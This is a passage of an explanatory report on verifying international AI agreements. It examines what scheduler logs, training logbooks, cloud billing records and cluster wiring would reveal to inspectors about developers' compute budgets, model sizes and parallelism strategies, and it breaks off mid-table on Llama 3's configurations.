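# What job logs, cluster layouts and hardware telemetry reveal about proprietary AI techniques

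## What might an inspector see at an AI facility, and what secrets lie behind it?

In arms control, verification means checking that the parties to an agreement keep to it. Governments that wanted to limit advanced AI might agree to cap the computing used for any one model, or to require safety tests before a model goes into wide use. Inspectors would then visit data centres to find out what the chips there are doing. Most of their evidence would come from records that operators already keep for their own purposes, such as logs of which job ran on which machines, wiring plans, and measurements of traffic and power. But these records also contain clues about how a developer builds its models, which developers guard closely.

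The inspected party is the state, company or operator whose facility the verifier examines. The verifier could be an international agency or, more awkwardly, a rival government with AI laboratories in its own country. Understanding what a verifier might learn beyond what it came to check requires a rough knowledge of how developers build a large model.

### A training run, step by step

A large language model is, mechanically, a very long list of numbers called parameters, which sit in a stack of layers. Training adjusts those numbers until the model predicts text well. The text arrives as tokens, meaning words or pieces of words, and the chips go round the same loop hundreds of thousands of times or more:

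1. They load a batch, a set of text passages that often runs to millions of tokens.
2. In the forward pass, the batch goes through the layers and the model produces a prediction for each next token.
3. In the backward pass, the software compares the predictions with the real text and works back through the layers. For every parameter it computes a gradient: which way, and how strongly, a small change in that parameter would affect the error.
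4. The optimiser, a rule for turning gradients into changes, updates every parameter. Most optimisers also keep running averages of past gradients.

One pass through the loop is a training step, and the rate at which steps repeat is the run's cadence. The software also periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters and usually of the optimiser's running averages, so that a crash does not destroy weeks of work.

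The amount of arithmetic in all this is quite predictable. The forward pass takes about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) per parameter per token, and the backward pass about twice as many. Hence a common rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Meta released Llama 3 in 2024 and described it in unusual detail. Its largest version has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

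Checkpoint sizes are predictable too, so anyone who knows the storage convention can work out a model's size from the size of one file. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives 980 gigabytes as the checkpoint size for a model with 70 billion parameters, or 14 bytes per parameter. This fits a common set-up that stores each parameter once in a 2-byte format and once in a 4-byte format, along with two running averages at 4 bytes each.

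### How the chips share the work

An H100, the Nvidia chip on which Meta trained Llama 3, has 80 gigabytes of memory. That 980-gigabyte checkpoint would fill the memory of more than twelve H100s before any training began, and a few dozen would take far too long to do the training computation. Llama 3 took about 54 days to train on 16,000 H100s, according to figures that Duan and colleagues cite.

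Chips of that generation typically sit eight to a server. Inside the server, special links and switches connect every chip to every other at up to 900 gigabytes a second, counting both directions. Traffic between servers goes over a network such as InfiniBand at 400 gigabits a second per link, about a ninth as fast. Newer designs extend the fast links across a whole rack. Servers in a rack connect to leaf switches, which connect to spine switches to form a pod, and core switches join the pods. Meta's cluster for Llama 3 had up to 24,000 chips in eight pods, and its top layer had only a seventh of the capacity that the pods could have filled. A separate network handles job management, storage and serving models to users.

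So communication is cheap inside a server, dearer inside a pod and dearest between pods, and engineers split up a model with that in mind. They have four main ways of doing it:

- Data parallelism divides the batch. Each group of chips holds its own copy of the model, works through its share of the text, and combines its gradients with those of the other groups at every step.
- Tensor parallelism divides the large matrices inside each layer. The chips then have to merge partial results again and again within a single step, so engineers usually keep this kind inside a server.
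- Pipeline parallelism divides the stack of layers. One group of chips holds the first few layers and passes its intermediate results to the group that holds the next few.
- Expert parallelism exists only for mixture-of-experts models, in which each token goes to a few of many sub-networks, the "experts". It places different experts on different chips, and the tokens travel to them and back.

Large runs combine these types of parallelism. For example, eight-way tensor, 16-way pipeline and 128-way data parallelism together occupy 8 × 16 × 128 = 16,384 chips. The combination is called the parallelism strategy, and it strongly affects how much useful work the hardware does. The usual measure is model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), the share of the chips' peak arithmetic that goes into the model's own calculations. Llama 3 reached 38% to 41%. A team that raised its MFU from 40% to 50% would get a quarter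 more training from the same chips in the same time.

### What inspectors might ask for

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) give the fullest early list of proposals in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. They describe ten methods for detecting two violations: an unauthorised training run (say, one above a FLOP threshold) and an unauthorised data centre. Five methods, including satellite images and customs data, need no permission from the suspected state. Two depend on special features in the chips. The other three are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers, which they call access-dependent because the suspected state has to let inspectors in.

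At a data centre, their inspectors would compare chip identifiers with the declared inventory, look for tampering and add up the site's computing power. They would also read the chips' activity logs to confirm that the chips ran only licensed code for declared purposes, and examine "records and transcripts of large-scale AI training activities". At a developer's offices, they might review code and interview staff. Visits could be periodic or at short notice, or inspectors could stay on site permanently.

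*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, adds technical detail. It divides verification into checking that declared uses of chips comply with the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. Its sources of evidence include network taps, which intercept the data that chips exchange, and analog sensors that measure quantities such as power. Together, this and the other proposals point to six kinds of record.

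| Record | What it contains | Treaty question it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Model, serial number and place of every chip | Does the site have more computing power than the agreement allows, or chips that nobody declared? |
| Scheduler log | Which job ran on which chips, when, for how long and how it ended | Did any run exceed the compute limit? Do the declared jobs account for all the chips' time? |
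| Wiring plan | Which chips connect to which switches, and how fast | Could these chips carry out a large training run at all? |
| Network flows | How much data passed between which machines, and when | Were chips training when the operator declared them to be serving users? Did two sites work on one model? |
| Chip telemetry | Power, temperature, utilisation and memory use of each chip over time | Does the declared job match what the hardware did? |
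| Facility power | Electricity use of the whole site | Is the site about as large, and as busy, as its owner declares? |

A verifier could tell whether a training run broke a compute limit from one line of a scheduler log, the type of chip and a fair guess at utilisation. An H100 can perform just under 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit formats common in training, so at 40% utilisation it performs roughly 1.4 × 10^18 in an hour. The 16,000 H100s used for Llama 3 make 20.7 million chip-hours over 54 days, or about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. That is three times a limit of 10^25, which Wasil and colleagues give as the approximate scale of the most powerful systems of 2024.

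One line of the log can prove a violation, but proving compliance takes the whole log, because the operator has to show that no such run took place. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls this procedure "compute accounting". The data centre keeps a registry of everything its chips do, the verifier checks the registry, and the operator then argues that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. In the example above, a run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 7 million chip-hours, or 18 days of the whole cluster. The operator would have to account for nearly everything else, including failed experiments and small test jobs.

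Wasil and colleagues name doctored logs as an obvious way of evading a data-centre inspection. The natural remedy is to check the log against a second record, such as power readings that should rise when a job starts or traffic that should stop when it ends. Even this may not be enough, because Scher and Thiergart think it would be hard to tell what chips are doing from non-invasive measures like power consumption if a well-resourced state were trying to disguise it. They think it would be more feasible if the verifier had temporary access to the code. They are more hopeful about limiting how chips are connected. Their example is a group of 128 chips with fast links inside the group and a connection to the outside that is too slow for training gradients but fast enough for the text that a finished model sends to its users. A verifier could check such a limit without seeing any code, which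 makes it one of the less intrusive ideas, while most of the others become more convincing as the verifier sees more.

Public reporting up to early December 2026 shows no agreement between states that provides for inspections of this kind. In September 2026, the United States and China decided to set up a regular dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents, but *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) found it unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report to the other. In November, President Trump and President Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions no means of checking compliance. Trump spoke against global AI regulation on the same trip (EconoTimes,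 *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The voluntary accord that American AI companies signed with Trump in September includes independent audits (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026), but it is a domestic arrangement.

Inspections therefore exist only as proposals. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have proposed an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of training. Verification is a key part of the proposal because the parties do not trust each other. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a more cautious paper from the Safe AI Forum, concludes that the available mechanisms differ in maturity and that practical, mutually acceptable arrangements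 still need research, testing, and talks with the authorities and the industry.

### What the inspected party would rather keep to itself

An AI company has several kinds of secret, and the best known are files: the model's weights (its trained parameters), the training data and the content that users type in. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. These files do not ordinarily appear in scheduler logs or power traces. Apart from single user conversations, they are also large enough that a data centre can watch for their transfer. Llama 3's largest model takes up some 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and its training text about 30 terabytes.

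Techniques are different, because a description of how somebody trained a model may fit on a page. An inspector could carry it out in a notebook, or in memory. In rough order of detail, the techniques and related facts that records might give away are these:

1. Total compute, the number in the worked example above. A verifier who checks a compute limit may well have to learn it.
2. Model size, the number of parameters and, in a mixture-of-experts model, how many of them each token uses. This lies uncomfortably close to total compute. Divide the 3 × 10^25 FLOP from the log by six times 15 trillion tokens and the answer is about 330 billion parameters, against a true figure of 405 billion. (Meta published the token count. For most recent models an outsider would have to guess it.)
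3. Parallelism strategy, meaning which of the four kinds of division the developer combined, and in what proportions.
4. Architecture: how many layers, how wide, how many experts, and which variant of attention (the mechanism by which the model weighs the words of a text against each other).
5. Hyperparameters, the settings that the developer picks and the training does not learn, such as the batch size, the optimiser and the learning rate, which governs how far each update moves the parameters.
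6. The schedule of runs. This covers which small experiments came before the big one, what crashed, how long the later stages of training took, and perhaps when the next large model is due.

The first five items describe a single model, but the last concerns a whole research programme. Duan and colleagues note that developing a language model involves many small jobs alongside the main training run, for fine-tuning and periodic evaluation, and a full scheduler log would list them all.

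According to the same survey, earlier AI systems came in many designs, but nearly all large language models use the transformer, with modifications to its two main parts. This makes a new model's architecture harder to keep secret, because an outsider can start from the common design. Much of the architecture can be described by a fairly small set of whole numbers, many of them multiples of some power of two, and a few well-placed measurements can rule out most of the combinations.

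Protecting an AI developer's files does not necessarily protect its techniques. Baker and colleagues define confidentiality as protecting sensitive information, "especially models, data, and code", from unauthorised access. This definition can include other secrets, and they warn that unrestrained verification could itself compromise sensitive information. But a regime could protect every model, dataset and line of code and still reveal items 1 to 6, because facts such as the duration of a training step are not models, data or code.

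### Managed access, and a verifier who takes notes

The Chemical Weapons Convention had to deal with trade secrets too, those of chemical companies. Its members can demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site in another member state at short notice. The convention balances this power with managed access, which is inspection under agreed limits that let the inspected party shield what is irrelevant to the treaty. At a plant that makes a new pesticide, for example, the operator may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also ask that sample analysis be limited to checking for chemicals on the treaty's lists and their breakdown products. Inspectors can then check for nerve agent without learning how the pesticide is made. In return, the inspected state must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it shielded has nothing to do with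 the suspicion.

Wasil and colleagues want something similar for AI: inspectors would get enough access to verify that no unauthorised training run is under way, and too little to see exactly which tasks the chips perform. They do not work out where that level lies, and it is not obvious that the ordinary records have one. The chemical test works because somebody wrote a list of forbidden molecules and a laboratory can look for those alone. A run's total compute has no such separate signature. The verifier arrives at it by multiplying chips, hours and utilisation, each of which is informative by itself. (Researchers are working on checks that would deliver the answer without the ingredients, but these are at an early stage.)

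Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, expects the users of AI chips to resist verification for fear of spies and saboteurs, but argues that nuclear negotiators have overcome comparable fears. Nearly all states agreed to disclose where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Baker says the comparison holds only if someone first develops private and secure ways to inspect chips. That condition is demanding because AI inspections could expose more than nuclear ones did. Under New START, the former US–Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, inspectors mostly counted things, such as the warheads on a missile, which didn't reveal how to build a warhead. Second-by-second telemetry from a training run is much closer to design information.

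How worried the inspected party should be depends on what it assumes about the verifier. A suitable model here is what cryptographers call an honest-but-curious party. Such a verifier follows the agreed procedure and does not bribe staff, plant devices or steal weights, which are real dangers but ones for ordinary security to handle. It gets the answer it is entitled to, such as whether the site stayed below the limit. It may also keep every record it lawfully sees, pass them all to its own country's AI engineers, and spend years comparing them with records of earlier visits and published research. A promise to use the records only for verification would be very hard to enforce, because the inspected party cannot see what happens to them afterwards.

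The verifier also distrusts the inspected party, which may be cheating, so it will not accept a bare assurance. It is entitled only to a yes or no, a single bit, while telemetry from a run like Llama 3's, at one reading per chip per second, would come to about 75 billion readings for each quantity measured.

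## What do scheduler logs and training logbooks reveal about compute budgets and recipes?

A scheduler assigns a cluster's chips to queued jobs. It stores a row of data about every job, and operators use these records to share out machines, bill departments and trace faults. A verifier checking compliance with a compute limit would probably ask for these records first.

Shanghai AI Laboratory has published six months of job records, from March to August 2023, from two clusters in its data centre Acme. Together the clusters have 4,704 Nvidia A100 chips, and they are used only to develop language models. The laboratory's paper *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) lists what the job log contains: submission, start and end times, final status (completed, cancelled or failed), the processors, chips and memory requested, and the working directory. Many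 schedulers also store the user, a job name, the number of restarts and the command that launched the job.

| Field | What it can give away |
|---|---|
| User | Which team ran the job and, over many jobs, how many people work on what |
| Job name | Often the purpose of the job and the name, size or version of the model |
| Chip count | The scale of the run |
| Start and end | Together with the chip count, the compute; also the dates of each stage of a project |
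| Exit code or status | Whether the job finished, crashed, or somebody stopped it |
| Restarts | How reliable the hardware and software are |
| Working directory | The name of a project, dataset or experiment |
| Command line | Possibly the recipe itself |

The command line is the most sensitive field. An example script in Nvidia's training software, Megatron-LM, trains a model the size of GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) and passes the number of layers, their width, the batch size, the learning rate and the parallelism strategy as plain arguments. A log that stored the full command would therefore contain most of what a rival wants. Other launchers read their settings from a file, in which case the log contains only the file's path. Job names are less explicit but still useful. The Shanghai researchers used them, along with the division that submitted each job, to sort Acme's jobs by purpose.

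A verifier can check a compute limit even if the operator deletes names, directories and commands from the copy of the log it hands over. The chip counts and times have to stay in some form, because the verifier uses them to calculate compute. It therefore matters how much a rival could learn from those alone.

### Compute from chips and hours

The training compute of a run is

C = chips × time × peak rate per chip × utilisation

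The log supplies the first two factors and the chip inventory the third. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta gives enough detail to refine the rough estimate of 3 × 10^25 operations for Llama 3. Its engineers ran 16,384 chips at about 400 trillion operations a second each, 41% of the peak. Over 54 days this makes

16,384 × 4 × 10^14 × (54 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 operations

Meta puts its compute budget for the full run at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs, so an estimate based on 54 days of training misses about a fifth of it. The 54 days that Duan and colleagues give as the length of the run are only the period over which Meta counted interruptions. At the same speed, the whole budget would take 67 days without interruptions. Meta also ran one stage on only 8,192 chips. A scheduler log would resolve these uncertainties, since it would list the dates and chip count of every segment of the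 run.

Utilisation is harder to determine because the log doesn't record it. Until recently 40% was a decent guess for a large run, but it would have been far off for Beam, a model from the AI company Reflection. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection pretrained Beam (the long first stage of training, on general text) for 21.9 days on 6,144 chips, each with a peak of 2,250 trillion operations a second. An inspector who assumed 40% utilisation would calculate 1.05 × 10^25 operations and might accuse the company of breaking a limit of 10^25.

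The true figure was about a third of that. Average utilisation was 18%, partly because the system took time to return to full speed after each restart. Only 77% of the 21.9 days went into training steps that Reflection kept. The rest went to restarts, work lost in crashes and other uses of the cluster. With both corrections, the formula gives 3.6 × 10^24.

The verifier could avoid guessing by assuming that the chips ran at their peak throughout, which gives an upper bound that no honest developer can exceed. For Beam, this bound is 2.6 × 10^25, more than seven times the corrected figure. A developer well inside the limit would then have to explain itself, most naturally by disclosing its real utilisation, which shows how good its engineers are. The peak is also uncertain, because an H100 works twice as fast in 8-bit number formats as in 16-bit ones and the log does not show which format a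 job used.

### From compute to model size

The rule of thumb C ≈ 6ND also estimates training compute, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Setting this equal to the hardware-based estimate gives N × D from the chip count and the run's start and end dates.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists parameters, tokens and compute for several well-known models. It gives GPT-3's compute as 3.14 × 10^23, and the rule yields 3.15 × 10^23. This match is only weak evidence that the rule is accurate, since developers usually calculate their totals with the same rule. Reflection provides a more helpful check. It estimates that the attention calculation itself, the main operation the rule leaves out, made up about 2% of Beam's pretraining compute.

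Recomputation causes a larger error. To save memory, some developers discard intermediate results during the forward pass and recalculate them in the backward pass. This adds about two operations per parameter per token, which raises the multiplier from 6 to 8. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) uses the multiplier of 8 in its formula for training time, 8TP/nX, where T is the number of tokens, P the number of parameters, n the number of chips and X the operations per second per chip.

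Recomputation seems to have raised the operation count for OPT-175B, a copy of GPT-3 that Meta trained in late 2021. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes a learning-rate schedule over 300 billion tokens. Six operations per parameter per token would give a total of 3.15 × 10^23, but Meta's published total is 4.3 × 10^23, close to the 4.2 × 10^23 that eight operations would give. An inspector who measured the chips' actual arithmetic and did not know about recomputation would overestimate parameters times tokens (N × D) by a third.

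To split the product, a rival needs one more fact or an assumption. A popular assumption is 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model of 2022 with 70 billion parameters and 1.34 trillion tokens. With D = 20N, the rule becomes C = 120N², and so

N = √(C / 120)

For Llama 3's 3.8 × 10^25 operations this gives about 560 billion parameters. The model has 405 billion. Other models come out better or much worse:

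| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens per parameter | Size if the ratio were 20 | Actual size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.1 × 10^23 | 1.7 | 51 billion | 175 billion |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 5.6 × 10^23 | 19 | 68 billion | 70 billion |
| Llama 3 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 39 | 560 billion | 405 billion |
| Apertus 70B (2025) | 6.7 × 10^24 | 214 | 240 billion | 70 billion |
| Beam (2026) | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1,020 | 170 billion | 23 billion active, 501 billion in total |

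(The compute for Apertus, an open Swiss model, comes from *Apertus* (2025); the figure for Beam is 6ND with its active parameters, the ones that each token uses.)

The guess has become less accurate since 2022, as developers have trained smaller models on far more text. Such models need more compute to train to a given quality but less to run. The error in the estimated size is only the square root of the error in the assumed ratio of training tokens to parameters. Beam's ratio is about 50 times the assumed one, so the estimate of its active size is wrong by a factor of seven. In a mixture-of-experts model, only the active parameters affect compute, so the log contains almost no information about the total parameter count.

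A rival with its own research could estimate a model's size from its compute more accurately than the rule of 20 allows. Meta fitted a scaling law, a formula that uses small runs to predict how best to divide a compute budget between parameters and tokens. For 3.8 × 10^25 operations, the formula gave an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, and Meta built almost exactly that. Another laboratory with similar data and aims might have guessed Llama 3's size from its compute to within a few per cent. Doing the same for Beam would have required knowing how much Reflection cared about cheap inference.

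The size of a full checkpoint can also reveal a model's parameter count. Beam's full pretraining checkpoint takes up 7.7 terabytes. At 14 bytes per parameter, the convention that fits Duan and colleagues' example, this implies 550 billion parameters, which is within 10% of the true figure. Step times, which are visible in network traffic, offer another way to estimate the count.

When a developer publishes a model's size and token count, as Reflection did, anyone with the log can also work out how efficiently the developer used its chips. For open models, this evidence of engineering quality may be the main secret in the log. Beam's training took 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about 13% of what 6,144 chips could have performed in 21.9 days at their peak.

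### The jobs around the big run

Most jobs in a full log are small. In Kalos, the newer of Acme's two clusters, pretraining made up 3.2% of jobs but 94.0% of chip time. Evaluation, in which developers test a model on benchmarks, made up 92.9% of jobs and 0.8% of chip time. The median job in both clusters lasted two minutes.

These proportions are quite distinctive. In Kalos, jobs on 256 chips or more took up over 96% of the chip time. In a trace that Alibaba published from a general-purpose AI cluster in 2020, single-chip jobs alone accounted for more than 68%. So a reader could probably tell from totals of this kind, with every name deleted, that Kalos belonged to someone building large language models. (Not every public trace is useful here. Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, list two large ones from Microsoft's Azure cloud,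 but those record requests to finished models, not training jobs.)

Job type also correlates with size. Acme's evaluation jobs typically used fewer than four chips, while its pretraining jobs often used more than 100. Evaluation jobs tend to arrive in batches because developers test each new checkpoint on many benchmarks at once. A burst of small jobs during a long run suggests that the developer is testing a new checkpoint, and the number of jobs may indicate how many benchmarks it uses.

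Small training runs are more revealing, because they show how a developer decides what to build. Before training the large Llama 3 model, Meta set a series of compute budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 operations. At each budget it trained models of several sizes and looked for the size with the lowest error. Across all the budgets, the models ranged from 40 million to 16 billion parameters. If each chip performs 400 trillion operations a second, the smallest budget comes to about four chip-hours and the largest to about 7,000. In a scheduler log, such an experiment would appear as groups of jobs. Jobs in the same group would use roughly the same number of chip-hours, and jobs in each successive group would use several times more.

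Reflection trained a "ladder" of models with roughly 300 million to 6 billion active parameters, all with the same number of tokens per parameter. At a fixed ratio, compute grows with the square of the parameter count, so the largest model in the ladder needs about 400 times as much compute as the smallest. A rival who recognised the pattern could take the square root of the ratio between two jobs' chip-hours to get the ratio of the models' sizes, though small models often run at lower utilisation, which would blur the result. The last model before Beam had about a quarter of Beam's active parameters and so needed about a fifteenth of its compute. An inspector who saw a run of that size could reasonably expect a much larger one soon.

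Reflection also required a ladder test for every change to the pretraining recipe, whether to the model, the data or the number formats, so each repetition of the test in the log would correspond to a proposed change. Occasionally the team combined many proposals and trained the next-largest model with all of them, which would appear in the log as a larger job after many small ones.

Hyperparameter sweeps show up differently in the log, as many jobs with the same chip count and almost the same duration, submitted close together. Reflection ran extensive sweeps on its smaller models and used them to predict the best learning rate for the large one. The log would show a rival which experiments a developer ran but not which of them worked, because a job takes just as long with a good learning rate as with a bad one, and the log contains no error figures.

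It is unclear how much of this an outsider could reconstruct. The patterns follow from how Meta and Reflection laid out their experiments, but the Shanghai researchers had job names and inside knowledge when they classified Acme's jobs. Real clusters are also messy. About 40% of Acme's jobs failed, and completed jobs used only 20% to 30% of the chip resources.

The size and duration of a failed job often indicate the cause, even without an exit code. Programming mistakes usually end a job quickly. In Acme, jobs that failed with a "type error", a common coding mistake, lasted 0.9 minutes on average. Infrastructure faults accounted for 11% of the failed jobs but more than 82% of the chip time that failed jobs used, because they tended to hit big runs that had been going for hours.

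Restart counts allow a rough comparison between developers. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in its 54 days, or one per 2,100 chip-days. Reflection had 103 recoveries during Beam's pretraining, or about one per 1,200 chip-days. *CCL-D* (Gu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports 91 interruptions in three months on a cluster of 1,000 chips, or about one per 1,000 chip-days. The three had different hardware and probably counted differently, so these rates can't reliably rank them. Still, Reflection lost about an hour on thousands of chips in a typical restart, so a rival with a worse record would want to know what rate was achievable.

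Logs can also show how a laboratory divides compute between stages of training. After pretraining, Reflection trained Beam with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. This stage ran for four weeks on about 10,500 chips, using roughly 294,000 chip-days compared with 135,000 for pretraining. The ratio can be calculated from each stage's start date, end date and chip count, and it is informative about a laboratory's strategy. The compute formula 6ND is less useful for reinforcement learning because about 80% of the machines were generating attempts at tasks, which requires only forward passes.

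### What engineers write down

A scheduler log is a by-product of running the cluster, while engineers keep a training logbook so that the next person on call knows what went wrong and what somebody tried. Reflection's two on-call engineers recorded every failure and restart in a shared logbook, with the time and the remedy, and later shifts searched it for earlier fixes. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of open models, says that teams have released complete logbooks only "on rare occasions".

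The best-known exception is OPT-175B. According to Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*, the release included all of the company's notes on developing the model. The logbook is 114 pages long. Zhang and colleagues report that two months of training on 992 chips involved at least 35 manual restarts, an estimated 70 or more automatic restarts, and the removal of over 100 machines from service.

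Those restarts would all look much alike in a scheduler log, but the engineers' notes show which followed hardware failures and which followed loss divergences. In a divergence, the loss, the measure of prediction error that training is supposed to reduce, shoots up and fails to come down. This happened several times, and the team found that it could rescue the run by going back to an earlier checkpoint and lowering the learning rate. Early on, it also tightened gradient clipping, a cap on the size of each update, from 1.0 to 0.3, which made training more stable. It tried a simpler optimiser, but progress stalled and it switched back. These details are all part of the training recipe, and knowing which attempts failed could save a competitor weeks.

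BigScience, an open research collaboration, disclosed more about the training of BLOOM, its 176-billion-parameter model. BigScience (2022) announced the start of training to the minute and published the number and width of the layers during the run. The project also updated a public copy of its training log every hour. The later paper, *BLOOM* (2022), reports one or two chip failures a week on 384 chips. The team had planned for the learning rate to fall over 410 billion tokens, the most its compute budget might have allowed, but training stopped before the decline was complete. A scheduler log would have recorded when the run stopped, but not the planned learning rate schedule.

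More recent open projects have also published training records. Marin, which trained a 32-billion-parameter model in public in 2025, posted notes on a spike after which the loss never returned to its old level. The team tried skipping the offending step, then switching to the Muon optimiser, which looked promising at first but later disappointed. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports that the project, which trained an open model with 65 billion parameters, kept four spare servers beside the 60 in use because hardware failed almost every week. Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* calls this kind of information "hidden knowledge" about how to train large models.

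The free text in the OPT logbook also reveals more than its editors intended. The logbook refers to the company that supplied the chips only as "CSP" (cloud service provider) or "cloud". Glenn Lockwood's web page *OPT-175B* identifies the company as Microsoft Azure, because tools with "cloud" in their names in the main logbook have "azure" instead in a companion logbook. The page also calculates from the dates, the chip count and the published total of operations that the run was making progress only 52% to 59% of the time.

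A verifier may end up seeing a developer's training logbook even though it doesn't need one to check a compute limit. Under the compute accounting that Scher and Thiergart describe, the operator has to explain where its chip-hours went, and large runs lose many to crashes and repeated work. The logbook is the obvious evidence that a three-day gap was a network fault and not a secret job. Planned stops can also need explaining. Meta had 47 in its 54 days, some for firmware upgrades and others for changes to the settings or the dataset. The scheduler log alone would not distinguish the two kinds, and a document that did would also show when Meta changed its recipe.

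### What cloud providers already see

Many developers rent their chips, so their cloud providers already have some of this information. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what such providers could do for regulators. At a minimum, a provider has billing records and can get basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. Heim and colleagues argue that this information is largely non-confidential and probably enough to determine what kind of work a customer is doing, such as large-scale training or inference, and how much compute it has used. A provider can't determine more detailed properties, such as the type of training data or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, without the customer's code and data.

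Billing data is usually less detailed than a scheduler log. A customer that rents whole servers for months can run its own scheduler on them, as Reflection did, and the provider's invoice then covers total machine-hours without listing individual jobs. The big pretraining run may still be recognisable if the customer rents extra capacity for it, but the ladders and sweeps can't be distinguished within the total.

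Some developers accept this exposure even to a competitor. Anthropic, for example, rents computing power from Google, which builds rival models. This suggests that developers will tolerate disclosing their total chip-hours, at least to a partner under contract. It is weaker evidence that they would tolerate inspections, because a developer can sue or leave a cloud provider that passes usage data to its own AI researchers, but neither remedy works against a foreign government.

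## What do a cluster's wiring and traffic reveal about how a model is split across chips?

A scheduler log lists the chips that worked on a job, but not how the developer divided the model among them. Outsiders can seldom look this up elsewhere. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on how training turns text into network traffic, notes that technical reports on leading models often omit the parallelism strategy, the placement of the chips and the layout of the network. A verifier may still ask about the network to check whether a site could carry out a large training run or is doing so now.

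### What the layout permits

Engineers fit the parallelism strategy to the network, so a cluster's wiring plan limits which strategies a developer can sensibly use. The most important number is the size of the fast domain, the group of chips connected by fast links. In Llama 3's cluster, the fast domain was a single server with eight chips.

Tensor parallelism needs these links most, so a fast domain of eight chips suggests at most eight-way tensor parallelism. *InfiniteHBD* (2025), which proposes much larger fast domains built with optical links, requires its scheduler to keep communication within a tensor-parallel group inside the fast domain and send everything else over the ordinary network. Expert parallelism also benefits from fast links, but developers sometimes run it across servers.

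A larger fast domain allows more ways to split a model, so its size reveals less about which one is in use. The Huawei system in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) joins 384 chips across 16 racks, and each server has as much bandwidth to the rest of the group as it has internally. *UB-Mesh* (2025), another Huawei design, scales to about 8,000 chips.

Outside the fast domain, the main clue is oversubscription. A layer of switches is oversubscribed if the machines below it can send more data than it can carry. In Llama 3's cluster, the layer between the pods of 3,072 chips was oversubscribed seven to one. If every chip had sent data to another pod at the same moment, each would have got about 57 of its 400 gigabits a second. *Towards Network Infrastructure Research for the Era of Large Language Models* describes larger pods in Alibaba's HPN, a network built for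 training language models. Each pod has 15,000 chips, and the layer between pods is oversubscribed 15 to one, which would leave each chip about 27 gigabits a second.

Links like these are unsuitable for tensor parallelism. Pipeline parallelism suits them because it sends little data. *MonkeyTree* (2026), a paper on congestion in shared clusters, finds that data-parallel traffic on the network is 7.5 times as large as pipeline traffic for a Llama model and 29.4 times as large for a GPT model. Data parallelism can also work over these links because it tolerates delay better and chips often combine their gradients in a ring, with each chip passing data only to the next. *MonkeyTree* points out that such a ring sends one flow into a rack and one out of it, regardless of how many of its members are in the rack. A ring can limit the number of flows between halls or buildings in the same way.

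Meta uses data parallelism across its longest links. Its network for more than 100,000 chips spans several buildings, and according to *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025), messages between buildings take 30 times as long as messages within a rack. The training system in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) therefore keeps each copy of the model inside one building, or one zone of a building, and sends only data-parallel traffic between them. Alibaba seems to have chosen pipeline parallelism instead. The blogger wuql20, in *[Paper Notes] Alibaba HPN*, reports that the company intended the layer between pods for pipeline traffic. So a rival who finds low-bandwidth links between two halls can guess that they carry either data-parallel or pipeline traffic, but can't tell which.

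A wiring plan can also reveal what its owner expects to build. Zhai and colleagues explain that no single job at Alibaba needed more than 10,000 chips, so a pod of 15,000 could hold the largest. A reader of the plan could have roughly guessed the size of the largest job, because there is little point in paying for a well-connected block much larger than that. Changes between plans are informative too. After Llama 3, Meta reduced the oversubscription between zones from 7:1 to 2.8:1 to support combining several kinds of parallelism at a larger scale. Anyone comparing the old and new plans would have seen that Meta expected heavier traffic between zones.

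### What the layout leaves open

The wiring does not show which strategy a particular job uses. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model with three different configurations on the same kind of cluster:

| Chips | Tensor | Context | Pipeline | Data | Chips per copy of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 8 | 1 | 16 | 64 | 128 |
| 16,384 | 8 | 1 | 16 | 128 | 128 |
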